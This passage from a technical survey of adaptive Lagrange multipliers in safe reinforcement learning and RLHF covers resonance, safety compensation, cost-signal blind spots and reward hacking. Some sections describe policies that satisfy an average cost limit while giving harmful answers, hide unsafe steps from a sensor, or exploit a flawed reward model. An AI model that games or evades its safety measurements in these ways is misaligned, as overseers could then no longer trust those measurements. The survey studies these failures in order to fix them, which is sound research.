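The analysis so far assumes that the task stays the same while the policy learns. In Baelde's motivating case, an agent bids for online advertising space and has to spend a set budget each day. λ is the weight on spending, and the task changes because traffic and competition vary by the hour.

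The simplest kind of change shifts the level of the cost up and down, whatever the policy does. The optimal λ then moves too, and no choice of step sizes can prevent that. At the worst frequency, λ swings roughly r times as much as it needs to when a and c are 1. For r = 100, and ignoring the clip at zero, Baelde calculated a worst-case swing of 22.3, when following the optimal λ required only 0.2. Still, the swing stays the same size over time.

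Growth becomes possible when the effect of an action on the cost varies. The same bid buys a different amount of advertising at 3 a.m. and at 9 p.m., so the slope c changes during the day. The two updates may also work with different slopes. The policy update needs a cost signal that it can differentiate, so it uses a cost critic, a network trained to predict costs. The multiplier needs only a number and uses the measured cost. Write c_p for the slope in the critic and c_m for the slope in the measurement, and define the energy of the oscillation as E = αx² + ηy². Leaving aside the forced swings just described, the two training equations give

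Ė = −2ηαa x² + 2ηα(c_m − c_p)xy.

The first term is friction and can only remove energy. If the slopes agree, the second term is zero, and in this continuous model no variation in the slope, however large, can make the swings grow. If the slopes disagree, the second term can add energy. It does this most effectively when the disagreement varies at twice the loop's natural frequency, an effect called parametric resonance. A child on a swing goes higher in a similar way by crouching and standing up twice in each cycle.

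Baelde proves that, to a first approximation, the swings grow if the mismatch divided by c exceeds 4ζ. With a and c at 1, this threshold is about 0.18 at r = 100. At r = 1 it is about 2, the largest mismatch the model allows. Simulations of the linear updates agreed. The measured threshold at r = 100 was 0.1802, and when r was 0.96 or below, no allowed mismatch made the swings grow. Mismatch therefore cannot make the swings grow in the regime that the convergence theorems describe.

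In all three libraries, the policy learns from a cost critic while λ responds to raw episode costs, so a mismatch between the two signals is possible by default. Baelde estimates that with OmniSafe's step sizes the resonant period would be about 970 updates. At one to ten minutes per update, that is between 16 hours and a week, a range that includes a daily cycle.

### An experiment with soft actor-critic

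Baelde used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, to test whether a neural-network learner behaves this way. Each episode has a single step, in which the agent picks a number θ between 0 and 1. The reward is θ − θ²/2 and the cost is c_t θ, with a limit of 0.3. The slope c_t varies around 1 in a sine wave that the agent cannot observe. Without this variation, the best action is 0.3 and the right multiplier is 0.7.

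The store holds 5,000 steps, or about 20 cycles at the resonant frequency, so the critic learns the average slope but not the variation. The multiplier uses the average cost of the last ten steps, so it responds to the variation. In a resonating run, λ swings at half the frequency of the cost variation. Baelde called a run locked if the amplitude of this swing was above 0.4. When the cost did not vary, the amplitude was 0.12 to 0.16.

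| Learner | r | Variation in slope | Locked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplier | 100 | ±40% | 10 of 10 at the resonant frequency, 29 of 50 over five frequencies |
| Plain multiplier | 10 | ±40% | 0 of 10 |
| Plain multiplier | 10 | ±80% | 9 of 10 at one frequency, 0 of 40 at four others |
| Plain multiplier | 1 | ±80% | 0 of 50 |
| Coherent cost critic | 1, 10 and 100 | ±40% or ±80% | 0 of 75 |
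| PID, with K_P = 1 | 100 | ±40% | 2 of 50 |

Before looking at the results, Baelde correctly predicted the comparisons between ratios for the plain multiplier. The runs with 80% variation used a limit of 0.15 to keep the best action within range. The coherent critic received the phase of the cycle as an extra input, so its predictions varied with the measured cost, and it never locked. A real system could use the time of day as this input, but only if its designers know what drives the variation.

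The linear analysis predicted that at least 6 of 10 PID runs at the resonant frequency would lock at a variation of 0.4, because the proportional term raises the threshold only from 0.15 to 0.30, but none did. Baelde attributes the error to the clip at zero, which the linear analysis leaves out. The varying cost also pushes λ up and down directly, with a calculated amplitude of 0.77 around an average of 0.7, so λ keeps hitting zero. In follow-up runs at variations of 0.30 and 0.35, 2 of 20 locked at the resonant frequency. The linear model had predicted 16 and a simulation that included the clip had predicted 9, so the clip explains only part of the error.

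The locked policies gained nothing from the swings in the weight. At the resonant frequency, the plain learner's return fell about 8%, from 0.248 without variation to 0.227. The return was 0.232 with PID and 0.238 with the coherent critic. The average cost stayed below the limit at every frequency tested, by between 0.002 and 0.040. A policy that exploited the moving weight should have earned more reward or exceeded the cost limit. These policies did neither, which suggests instability rather than exploitation.

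Baelde mainly recommends using the same cost estimate for both updates. The simplest way is to update λ from the critic's prediction, but any constant error in the critic then shifts the constraint. For instance, if the critic underestimates the cost by 5, the policy settles at 5 over the limit. Designers can detect this error by comparing the predictions with the raw costs, and correct for it by moving the target.

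### How far the linear model reaches

The spring equation describes small movements around a solution where the constraint binds and λ stays above zero. With more than one policy parameter, a single a and c describe the loop exactly only in special cases, such as when the cost gradient lines up with one of the directions of curvature. Baelde extends the result to several constraints only if they all vary together. The experiment is also far simpler than a robot task. Its episodes last one step, and it updates the policy with plain gradient steps, whereas most libraries use Adam.

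One earlier finding seems to contradict the model. K_I plays the role of α, so raising it should reduce damping, but Stooke and colleagues found that the cost oscillations shrank and eventually disappeared as they raised K_I. Baelde does not resolve the conflict. The proposed explanation, still untested, is that the policy's own learning produces disturbances at a roughly fixed frequency, and that a larger α moves the system's natural frequency away from it.

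Part of the answer may be that Baelde's result on amplification concerns λ, whereas Stooke and colleagues plotted the cost. In the one-parameter model, when damping is light and λ oscillates with amplitude 1, the policy parameter oscillates with amplitude 1/√r. A fast multiplier can therefore hold the cost steady while λ swings widely, which fits what Stooke and colleagues saw at K_I = 0.1.

### Adjusting the policy's step size

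Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave the multiplier's rule alone and adapt the policy's step size to λ, because a step that suits a small λ can overshoot at a large one. In a task with a simulated car, a step size of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 with λ fixed at 1, and the reverse held with λ fixed at 5. From bounds on the error of each policy update, they derive two rules, of which the simpler is

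η = H₁ / (λ + H₂).

With the paper's settings of H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3, the step size is 0.00025 at λ = 1 and half that at λ = 5. For plain gradient steps, dividing the objective by 1 + λ has the same effect as setting H₂ = 1.

In two of four simulated tasks, both rules did better than every constant step size that Chen and colleagues tried, and in the other two they matched the best one. They also made the return less sensitive to the choice of step size. When the step sizes were scaled over a twentyfold range in the car task, the average return was 514 with constant steps and about 530 with either rule, and it varied less than half as much with the rules. The average cost, which had a limit of 10, was 9.0 with constant steps, 11.0 with the simpler rule and 9.9 with the other, so the simpler rule got part of its return by violating the limit. All these runs also used PID updates for λ. In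 the spring model, a smaller policy step by itself raises r and lowers the damping, so the benefit probably comes from preventing overshoot within each policy update.

### Newer rules for the multiplier

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection. It continually estimates the combined effect on the cost of everything besides λ, and sets λ to counteract it. The target for the cost starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the limit, so that a large violation at the start of training does not make λ rise sharply. PID control is a special case of the resulting rule, and they prove that, with suitable settings, the rule lags less than an integral controller. On OmniSafe's benchmark tasks, it reduced the frequency of violations by up to 74% and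 their size by up to 89%, though the typical reductions may be much smaller.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do away with the running sum. For a fixed policy, the λ that minimises the Lagrangian switches between zero and its maximum as the cost crosses the limit. Their method replaces this switch with a smooth response, computed afresh from each batch:

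λ = β × max(0, average cost + weighted average cost − limit),

up to a maximum of 10. The weighted average gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. It depends on λ itself, so a short numerical search finds the value that fits. If every episode costs the same, then with their β of 0.1 and a limit of 25 the penalty starts at a cost of 12.5, and λ reaches 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the limit.

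This resembles a proportional controller that starts to act well below the limit. Because it keeps no running sum, it avoids the quarter-cycle lag, but the cost isn't guaranteed to settle exactly at the limit. Yu and colleagues prove that the method finds the constrained optimum if β has one particular value, which depends on the unknown λ\*.

In tests on two simulated walking robots, replacing an ordinary multiplier with this method cut the share of updates with a violation from 38.7% to 6.7% on a four-legged robot and from 41.7% to 13.0% on a two-legged one. The final return on the four-legged robot was almost the same, at 3,200 against 3,206. λ moved about twelve times as much per update as the ordinary multiplier, so a steadier weight cannot explain the improvement.

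An ordinary multiplier targets the limit itself, so noise alone will push many updates over it. Some of the gain must therefore come from aiming lower. To separate this from the effect of responding to the current average cost, Yu and colleagues also tested a variant that starts to penalise at the same cost but uses a fixed margin. It violated the limit in 24.8% of updates on the four-legged robot, so responding to the average cost also contributes to the gain.

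They also report results on HASARD, a set of tasks with a first-person camera view. Their method was the only one whose average cost stayed within the budget in all 18 settings. PID control exceeded it in nine, but never by more than 5%. In one setting the new method earned a reward of 19.5, compared with 9.0 for PID and 9.7 for PPO without any constraint. A better multiplier alone is unlikely to explain a reward twice that of unconstrained training. The figures for the other methods came from archived runs, which may have differed in other ways.

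### A separate multiplier for every state

A single multiplier λ weights the penalty equally in every state, which can make a policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Some methods instead train a second neural network that outputs a different multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such networks oscillate even more than a single multiplier. Raising the penalty in one state also raises it in similar states, including safe ones. Once the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, training on other states can overwrite the penalty there.

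Zhang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty that responds to violations immediately, while the multipliers are still adjusting. They also train the multiplier network by ordinary regression instead of having it follow the gradient of the Lagrangian. The target for each state is the result of the usual multiplier update with that state's violation. They report steadier training, higher return and better safety than with earlier methods.

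A policy can appear to steer its own penalties, even though each update depends only on the current multipliers. The policy avoids a dangerous state, the penalty for that state fades, and the policy returns while the penalty is low.

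## Can a policy meet a constraint on average and still be unsafe in many cases?

Even after the oscillations die out, a policy that stays within its limit can be unsafe in some episodes, because the limit applies only to the average cost. With a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, a robot may have nine episodes with none and a tenth with 250. In the convergence theorems, slack in one training round cancels violations in another, but here the cancellation happens within a single, fully trained policy, so further training does not remove it. The cancellation can be much larger in language-model training, where costs can be negative.

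### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons which of two responses people prefer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined this method with constrained reinforcement learning and became the first well-known use of a Lagrange multiplier in language-model alignment. Annotators ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled every response as safe or unsafe. A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a separate cost model was trained on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost model's output C is positive for responses it classes as unsafe and negative for those it classes as safe.

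The original goal was to keep the cost C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning has no simple way to enforce that, so Dai and colleagues constrained the expected cost instead. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for relaxing the constraint, since a network would otherwise have to keep the cost of every possible response below zero. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the expected-cost constraint as standard.

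During training, a moving average of the cost model's outputs drives the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ × (average cost − limit).

Because the rule changes the logarithm, λ can shrink towards zero but never reaches it. Otherwise it behaves like the plain update.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model was also more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round used newly collected preference data and the later rounds added prompts researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

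### Very safe answers pay for unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the weakness of a constraint on average cost "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe. If all responses had one of these two costs, up to two-thirds could be unsafe without the average rising above zero.

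In the robot tasks, an episode's cost cannot go below zero, so a perfect episode offsets at most 25 units of excess cost in other episodes. The cost model in Safe RLHF has no lower limit on its scores. Part of its training loss keeps falling as the scores of safe responses move further below zero, so a score of −10 may largely reflect how clearly safe a response is. Averaging lets that score offset the cost of a harmful answer to another user, even though the safe answer does nothing to undo the harm.

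The average cost also determines how λ changes. In the first round, Dai and colleagues started with λ = 1 and a step size α of 0.01. If the costs stayed at −10 and 5, averaging −2.5, λ would halve in about 40 updates and again after another 80. The plain update would reduce λ to zero within the first 40 updates.

Suppose the model could also refuse the second prompt, at a cost of −1 and with 3 points less reward than the harmful answer. Refusing lowers the cost by 6, so it gives the higher penalised reward when 6λ > 3, or λ > 0.5. At λ = 1 the model refuses. The average cost is then −5.5, and λ falls to 0.5 in about 18 updates. Once λ drops below 0.5, the harmful answer scores higher and the model switches to it. The average cost rises to −2.5, which is still under the limit, so λ keeps falling and the model never switches back. If the first answer had cost −4 instead of −10, the average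 after the switch would have been 0.5, and λ would have risen again.

The penalty for a harmful answer to one prompt thus depends on how safe the answers to other prompts are. The model doesn't need foresight to give the harmful answer, since each choice is the best one at the current λ. The multiplier is also working properly. The harmful answer earns more reward and the average stays within the limit, so the answer is part of the correct solution to the problem the designers specified.

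Peng and colleagues looked for the effect in training by fine-tuning Alpaca-7B on sets of prompts for which its average cost started above, near or below zero. In the set that started below zero, nearly half of the responses were unsafe, and Safe RLHF did not improve safety further. In their training logs, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF training.

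### Removing the credit for very safe answers

Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces the cost C with max(C, 0). The costs in the example become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. This average can be zero only if every response is safe, so requiring it to be zero restores the original goal. The weight follows

λ ← min(λ_max, λ + α × average of max(C, 0)).

This rule can never lower λ. With the Alpaca-7B settings (a step size of 0.1 and λ between 1 and 15), the two answers in the example would push λ from its minimum to its maximum in 56 updates. RePO also changes the policy update so that it trains safe answers for reward alone and penalizes only unsafe ones. The policy therefore gains nothing by making a safe answer even safer.

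No policy can keep a rectified cost strictly below zero, so Slater's condition fails, and the duality theorems no longer guarantee a zero duality gap or a finite bound on the right λ. Peng and colleagues therefore describe their λ as a penalty that never decreases rather than as a Lagrange multiplier.

By the end of RePO training, only a few responses per batch were unsafe. The next table gives results on test prompts, scored by the reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues. Helpfulness is the change in average reward from the starting model.

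| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

In the clearest case, the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost 7 points below the limit, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe. RePO did not eliminate unsafe responses either. On a different set of prompts, many of them malicious or hateful, GPT-4o judged 72% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's answers safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF.

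The scores in the table show no loss of helpfulness from rectification. But they come from the same reward model that supplied the training signal, and the test prompts came from a safety dataset. Peng and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare answers directly, but they instructed it to prioritise harmlessness. They did not test for over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A penalty that can only grow seems likely to reduce helpfulness most on such requests, so its full effect on helpfulness is unknown.

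### What does adaptation add?

Costs can offset each other even if λ stays fixed during use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calibrates λ once on a small set of prompts and holds it fixed. In the simplest version, a language model writes several responses and the method picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. The calibration aims to keep expected cost within a limit, so very safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

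With a fixed weight, however, the answers to one prompt do not change the penalty for harm on another. In the example above, a model trained at a constant λ of 1 would keep refusing the second prompt, however safe its first answer was. An adaptive λ links the prompts because it lowers the penalty for harm on all of them once the average harm is low enough.

Dai and colleagues considered this relaxation an advantage. They report that λ became smaller once the model met the constraint, which kept training from sacrificing helpfulness for more harmlessness. Their adaptive version also did better than seven fixed weights, but they compared win rates against the starting model, which do not measure whether the adaptive version produced more unsafe responses at the same average cost.

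RePO differs from Safe RLHF in several ways at once, although Peng and colleagues present their comparison as a test of rectification alone. Under RePO, safe answers earn no credit in the policy's objective or in the average that drives λ, and λ cannot fall. Peng and colleagues did not train a model with a fixed, unrectified penalty, which would have shown how much of the harm comes from the relaxation. The Alpaca comparison is also flawed because it used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had published after their first round. For Llama, Peng and colleagues trained both versions, but gave the policy a learning rate 2.5 times as high under RePO.

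Relaxation is probably not the whole explanation. In both Llama runs, λ had to stay between 1 and 80. The policy update divides by 1 + λ, so under Safe RLHF the cost always had at least half of the total weight, yet 23% of responses were still unsafe. The experiments show that training on average cost can leave many responses unsafe, but they don't separate the effect of a falling λ from that of adding up positive and negative costs. Comparing an ordinary run with one where λ is frozen just before the average reaches the limit would help separate the two effects. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) is one of the methods that don't use an adaptive weight.

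### Stricter constraints on cost

The simplest fix is to lower the limit, which makes unsafe answers harder to offset but doesn't rule them out. Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0 in their first round and −3 in the other two. The answers at −10 and 5 average −2.5, which would violate a limit of −3. But if the first answer had a cost of −13, the average would be −4 and the pair would pass.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness, which is that an average measured on a sample may be lower than the true one. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains against a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

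average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit.

The algorithm then tests the trained model on prompts it had set aside and computes an upper bound on the true average. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". If the sample average is roughly normally distributed and users' prompts resemble the test prompts, the chance of returning a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most δ, a number the user picks.

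This guarantee covers the average and not the individual response. Take a model whose responses cost −10 half of the time and 5 the other half. The average is −2.5 and the standard deviation 7.5. With 4,000 test responses and δ = 10%, the upper bound is

−2.5 + 1.28 × 7.5 / √4,000 ≈ −2.35,

so the model passes a limit of zero with half of its responses unsafe. The pessimistic constraint does discourage such a wide spread during training, but K shrinks as the batches and the test set get larger.

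Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a small model with δ = 10%, and it never returned a model over the limit. Zero failures in 30 runs barely supports a failure rate below 10%. They also trained one model per method at each of five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. In a comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, and it preferred HC-RLHF for helpfulness by 55 to 30. The pessimistic constraint seems to improve responses as well as the estimate of the average, although these comparisons rest on a single trained model for each method.

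*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. It compares the policy with a reference policy and aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every cost level t,

share of the policy's responses above t ≤ share of the reference's responses above t.

At t = 0, the condition forbids the policy from being unsafe more often than the reference, and at higher values it similarly limits how often more severe harm occurs. Each level has its own condition, so extra safety at −10 cannot make up for a violation at 5. In training, the method replaces the exact condition with a smoother measure of how far the policy violates it, and designers can give more weight to the most harmful responses. However, the protection depends on how safe the reference is. If half of the reference's responses are unsafe, half of the policy's responses can be unsafe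 without violating the condition.

### A separate multiplier for each budget

Another way to limit compensation is to divide the cases into groups and give each group its own constraint. Zhang and colleagues take this to an extreme by training a second network to give each state its own multiplier. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) use a handful of groups in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They train language-model agents to carry out multi-step tasks within a budget of steps, tool calls or generated tokens. The budget changes from episode to episode and is given in the prompt.

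A single constraint on overspending would let an agent break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. In training, each of six budgets is equally likely. An agent that overspends in 30% of episodes at the tightest budget and never at the other five has an overall rate of 5%, which is the rate that Lamb and colleagues permit. They therefore apply the 5% limit to each budget b separately, with its own multiplier:

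λ_b ← λ_b + β × (overspend rate at b − 0.05),

where β is the step size and λ_b stays between zero and a cap. In the example, the multiplier for the tightest budget would rise and the others would stay at zero. Overspending counts as a yes-or-no event, so finishing far below the budget earns no more credit than finishing just inside it. Compensation is still possible between tasks with the same budget, and an agent can overspend on hard tasks if it stays within budget on enough easy ones.

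Smaller groups also mean less data for each multiplier. For the larger of the two models, each update used eight combinations of task and budget, with eight attempts at each. If a budget appears in only one of those combinations, a single attempt that exceeds it makes the measured violation rate 12.5%, more than twice the permitted rate.

Lamb and colleagues compared ten ways of rewarding agents for staying within budget. At each budget, they found the method that most often solved the task without going over, and measured how far the other methods fell short of its success rate. Rate, which uses only a learned multiplier, fell short by 7.5 percentage points on average. Dual, which also penalizes the size of the overrun, had the smallest average shortfall, at 2.9 points. A simple rule with no multiplier, which gives zero reward to any attempt over budget, came second at 3.3 points.

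Rate has a weakness that increasing λ cannot fix. The training algorithm scores each attempt relative to the average of the eight attempts at the same task and budget, so if all eight overspend, the λ penalty lowers every score equally and cancels out. Dual's extra penalty can still distinguish a small overspend from a large one. The comparison does not measure the benefit of using separate multipliers for different budgets, because none of the ten methods used a single multiplier for all budgets. Most of the results come from one training run per method.

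The cap on λ_b can also let the agent exceed a budget more than 5% of the time. Lamb and colleagues set the cap so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget. Once λ_b reaches the cap, it cannot rise further to discourage overruns at that budget. For strict budgets, they recommend a hard cutoff that stops the agent when its budget runs out.

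## What happens when the cost signal that drives the weight is wrong?

Stricter limits, rectified costs and separate multipliers all rely on an accurate cost signal. If the signal misses some of the harm, a policy can satisfy every measured constraint and still do more harm than the designers allowed. An adaptive weight adds a second problem, because the same faulty signal also determines how heavily harm is penalized.

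### How a blind spot changes the weight

The feedback runs in four steps:

1. Training finds a behaviour that lowers the measured cost but does as much harm as before. The penalty applies only to the measured cost, so this behaviour scores better and becomes more common.
2. The measured cost drops below the limit, and λ falls.
3. At the lower λ, reward counts for more, so risky behaviour of every kind pays better.
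4. The policy takes more risks until the measured cost is back at the limit. The unmeasured harm comes on top.

With a fixed weight, only the first step happens. The policy needs no foresight in either case.

Suppose a robot is limited to 25 unsafe steps per episode. Unsafe steps earn reward by saving time, but each one earns less than the last. After x unsafe steps, one more adds about 4 − 0.08x. The policy keeps taking them until the reward for the next one equals its penalty. If the sensor counts every unsafe step, the penalty per step is λ, which settles at 4 − 0.08 × 25 = 2. If the sensor misses one unsafe step in five, the average penalty per unsafe step is only 0.8λ.

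| Case | λ | Measured cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor counts everything | 2 | 25 | 25 |
| Sensor misses 20%, λ fixed | 2 | 24 | 30 |
| Sensor misses 20%, λ adapts | 1.875 | 25 | 31.25 |

The blind spot alone adds 5 unsafe steps, and the falling weight adds another 1.25. Larger blind spots widen the gap between the fixed and adaptive weights. If the sensor missed half of the unsafe steps, the true cost would be 37.5 with the fixed weight and 50 with the adaptive one. In the adaptive case, λ would reach zero and the constraint would have no effect. The measured cost would still be 25, so the problem would not be visible in the training curves.

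Adapting the weight can also lower the true cost when the sensor misses some of it. With an adaptive weight and a constant missing share h, the true cost settles at the limit divided by 1 − h for as long as λ stays above zero. With a fixed weight, the true cost depends on how much reward the extra risk brings. Suppose each further unsafe step added 3 − 0.04x to the reward, so that returns diminished more slowly. The fixed weight of 2 would then allow 35 unsafe steps, of which the sensor would count 28. An adaptive λ would rise to about 2.19 and bring the true cost down to 31.25.

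A falling λ also weakens the incentive to hide harm, because hiding an unsafe step avoids a penalty of exactly λ. If hiding a step reduces reward by 0.5, the policy no longer benefits from hiding once λ drops below 0.5. Suppose the robot in the first example could hide as many steps as it liked, losing 0.5 in reward for each. With λ fixed at 2, it would take 43.75 unsafe steps and hide them all. With an adaptive weight, λ would hover around 0.5, and the robot would take the same number of unsafe steps but hide fewer of them. The extra harm from adaptation is therefore largest when the policy can hide a certain share of its unsafe behaviour without losing reward and cannot easily hide more.

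### Cost critics that estimate too low

The signal can be wrong even if the cost function counts every unsafe event. Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, learn from stored experience that earlier policies collected. They need fewer trials than on-policy methods such as PPO, but they rely on a critic to estimate the current policy's cost. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why these estimates tend to be too low.

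The policy favors actions with a low estimated cost, so it tends to pick those whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 26, and each estimate is independently 3 too high or 3 too low with equal probability. The errors average zero, but the lowest of the ten estimates is 23 in all but one of 1,024 cases. If the cost limit is 25, λ then falls when it should rise. The error also spreads, because the critic learns partly from its own predictions about later states.

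Errors in the reward estimate do less damage than errors in the cost estimate. Reward errors are harmless as long as the better action still gets the higher estimate, whereas λ depends on how the cost compares with an absolute limit. Updating λ from measured episode costs can correct a constant error in the critic, but it also allows the resonance that Baelde described.

Wu and colleagues checked the cost estimates of SAC-Lag, which is soft actor-critic with an ordinary multiplier, by running the current policy for 100 episodes and averaging the actual costs. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly. Results from Yu and colleagues are consistent with this. In their tests on five simulated robots with a cost limit of 25, the off-policy method exceeded the limit on three, with costs of about 42, 44 and 31, while the corresponding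 PPO method exceeded it on one, with a cost of 28. Yu and colleagues do not attribute this gap to underestimation, and other differences between the algorithms could also explain it.

The remedy of Wu and colleagues, called CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), trains several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights. It then uses a deliberately high estimate:

mean of the critics + k × standard deviation of the critics.

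If four critics estimate 20, 22, 26 and 28, the mean is 24 and the standard deviation is about 3.2. With k = 0.5, adding half the standard deviation to the mean gives 25.6, so a policy that seemed within a limit of 25 now counts as over it. The critics' estimates differ most where they have little data, so the added term also steers the policy away from unfamiliar actions.

Too much caution would rule out good policies, so CAL adds the quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian, which damps the oscillations. A steadier policy collects more data about its own behaviour, so the critics' estimates converge and the safety margin shrinks by itself. In the experiments, the high cost estimate approached the true cost over time. With k = 0, violations were much more frequent, and on two robot tasks training never produced a policy that met the constraint.

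Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the bidding policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL still violated advertisers' return-on-investment targets at a rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. It also brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method.

Sparse costs remain difficult to estimate. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, where unsafe events were rare, even the high estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) tested CAL and other earlier off-policy methods on five navigation tasks, and found that every method's cost estimates were either too cautious or unstable. Their own method, COX-Q, pools the predictions of several critics, each of which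 predicts a distribution of costs instead of an average. The error in its cost estimates converged to zero, but it also underestimated costs early in training, when the policy exceeded its cost limit. They conclude that when costs are sparse, underestimation is the main bottleneck, ahead of how the agent explores.

Li and colleagues also trained simulated cars and counted collisions in 2,000 test drives per scenario.

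| Scenario | SAC-Lag | CAL | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 | 186 | 99 |
| Intersection | 33 | 23 | 12 |
| T-junction | 55 | 36 | 21 |

During training, CAL had the fewest collisions and off-road events of the three in every scenario. Each figure comes from a single training run. COX-Q also explores differently, so better cost estimates may explain only part of its advantage.

None of these methods can detect harm that the cost function leaves out. If the sensor never records a certain kind of collision, all the critics learn from the same incomplete data and produce the same wrong cost estimate. The safety margin is then small, because it depends on how much the critics' estimates differ.

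### Stopping before a reward model becomes misleading

In language-model training, the signal usually comes from a learned reward model. Past a certain point, higher scores from this model go with worse answers, an effect called over-optimisation. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to prevent this with Lagrange multipliers.

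They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of text quality stood in for human judgement. When they trained on either reward alone, this quality score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the score peaked the reward's proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, the pair of reward values that gave the highest quality score differed from the two separate proxy points.

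The proxy points then served as limits. In one version, the model's main objective was to stay close to the original GPT-2, and the multipliers pushed each reward up to its proxy point. After that, the reward's weight could fall to zero, or the multiplier could keep adjusting to hold the reward there. Moskovitz and colleagues report that the method improved the quality score. They also found a way to locate the proxy points during a single training run.

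Here a falling weight is a safeguard because it stops training from pursuing a reward that has become misleading. But finding the proxy points requires at least occasional access to the true quality measure. The multiplier also responds only to the reward's average value, so a model could reach the target average while giving the wrong kind of answer.

A learned signal may also become less accurate as the policy changes. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared a reward model's preferences with those of a stronger model that served as ground truth. The two agreed on 76% of pairs when the reward model's training data supported the response and on 58% when it did not. Unsupported responses became more common during training. The share of harm that a learned cost model misses could also grow during training,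 whereas the robot example kept it at 20%. Dai, Chen and colleagues also criticise Moskovitz and colleagues' method because it keeps the policy near the initial model even where the reward model is still reliable.

### A thermostat for detected reward hacking

A more recent method applies the multiplier directly to signs of reward hacking. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a language model that has already learned to hack its reward. It trains a new reward network to distinguish this model's responses from those of the model before RLHF. The network approximates what RLHF taught the model to pursue. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, then splits the reconstructed reward into parts that people can inspect.

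The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking to find the features responsible for it. It flags features that raise the reward on these examples by much more than usual. The flagged features make up the hacking part of the reward, and the rest is the clean part. The paper's Method A drops the hacking part, and Method B subtracts it with a fixed weight that designers must tune. Method C trains the model to increase the clean part, while an ordinary multiplier limits the average hacking part to a ceiling, typically 10% to 20% of its original level. Beigi and colleagues compare this multiplier to an automatic thermostat.

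The next table shows results in two settings. The gap is the flawed reward minus the true reward in an artificial task, and the refusal rates come from a model that had become too cautious.

| Training | Gap | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the flawed reward | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Method A, no penalty | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Method B, fixed penalty | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
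| Method C, adaptive penalty | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |

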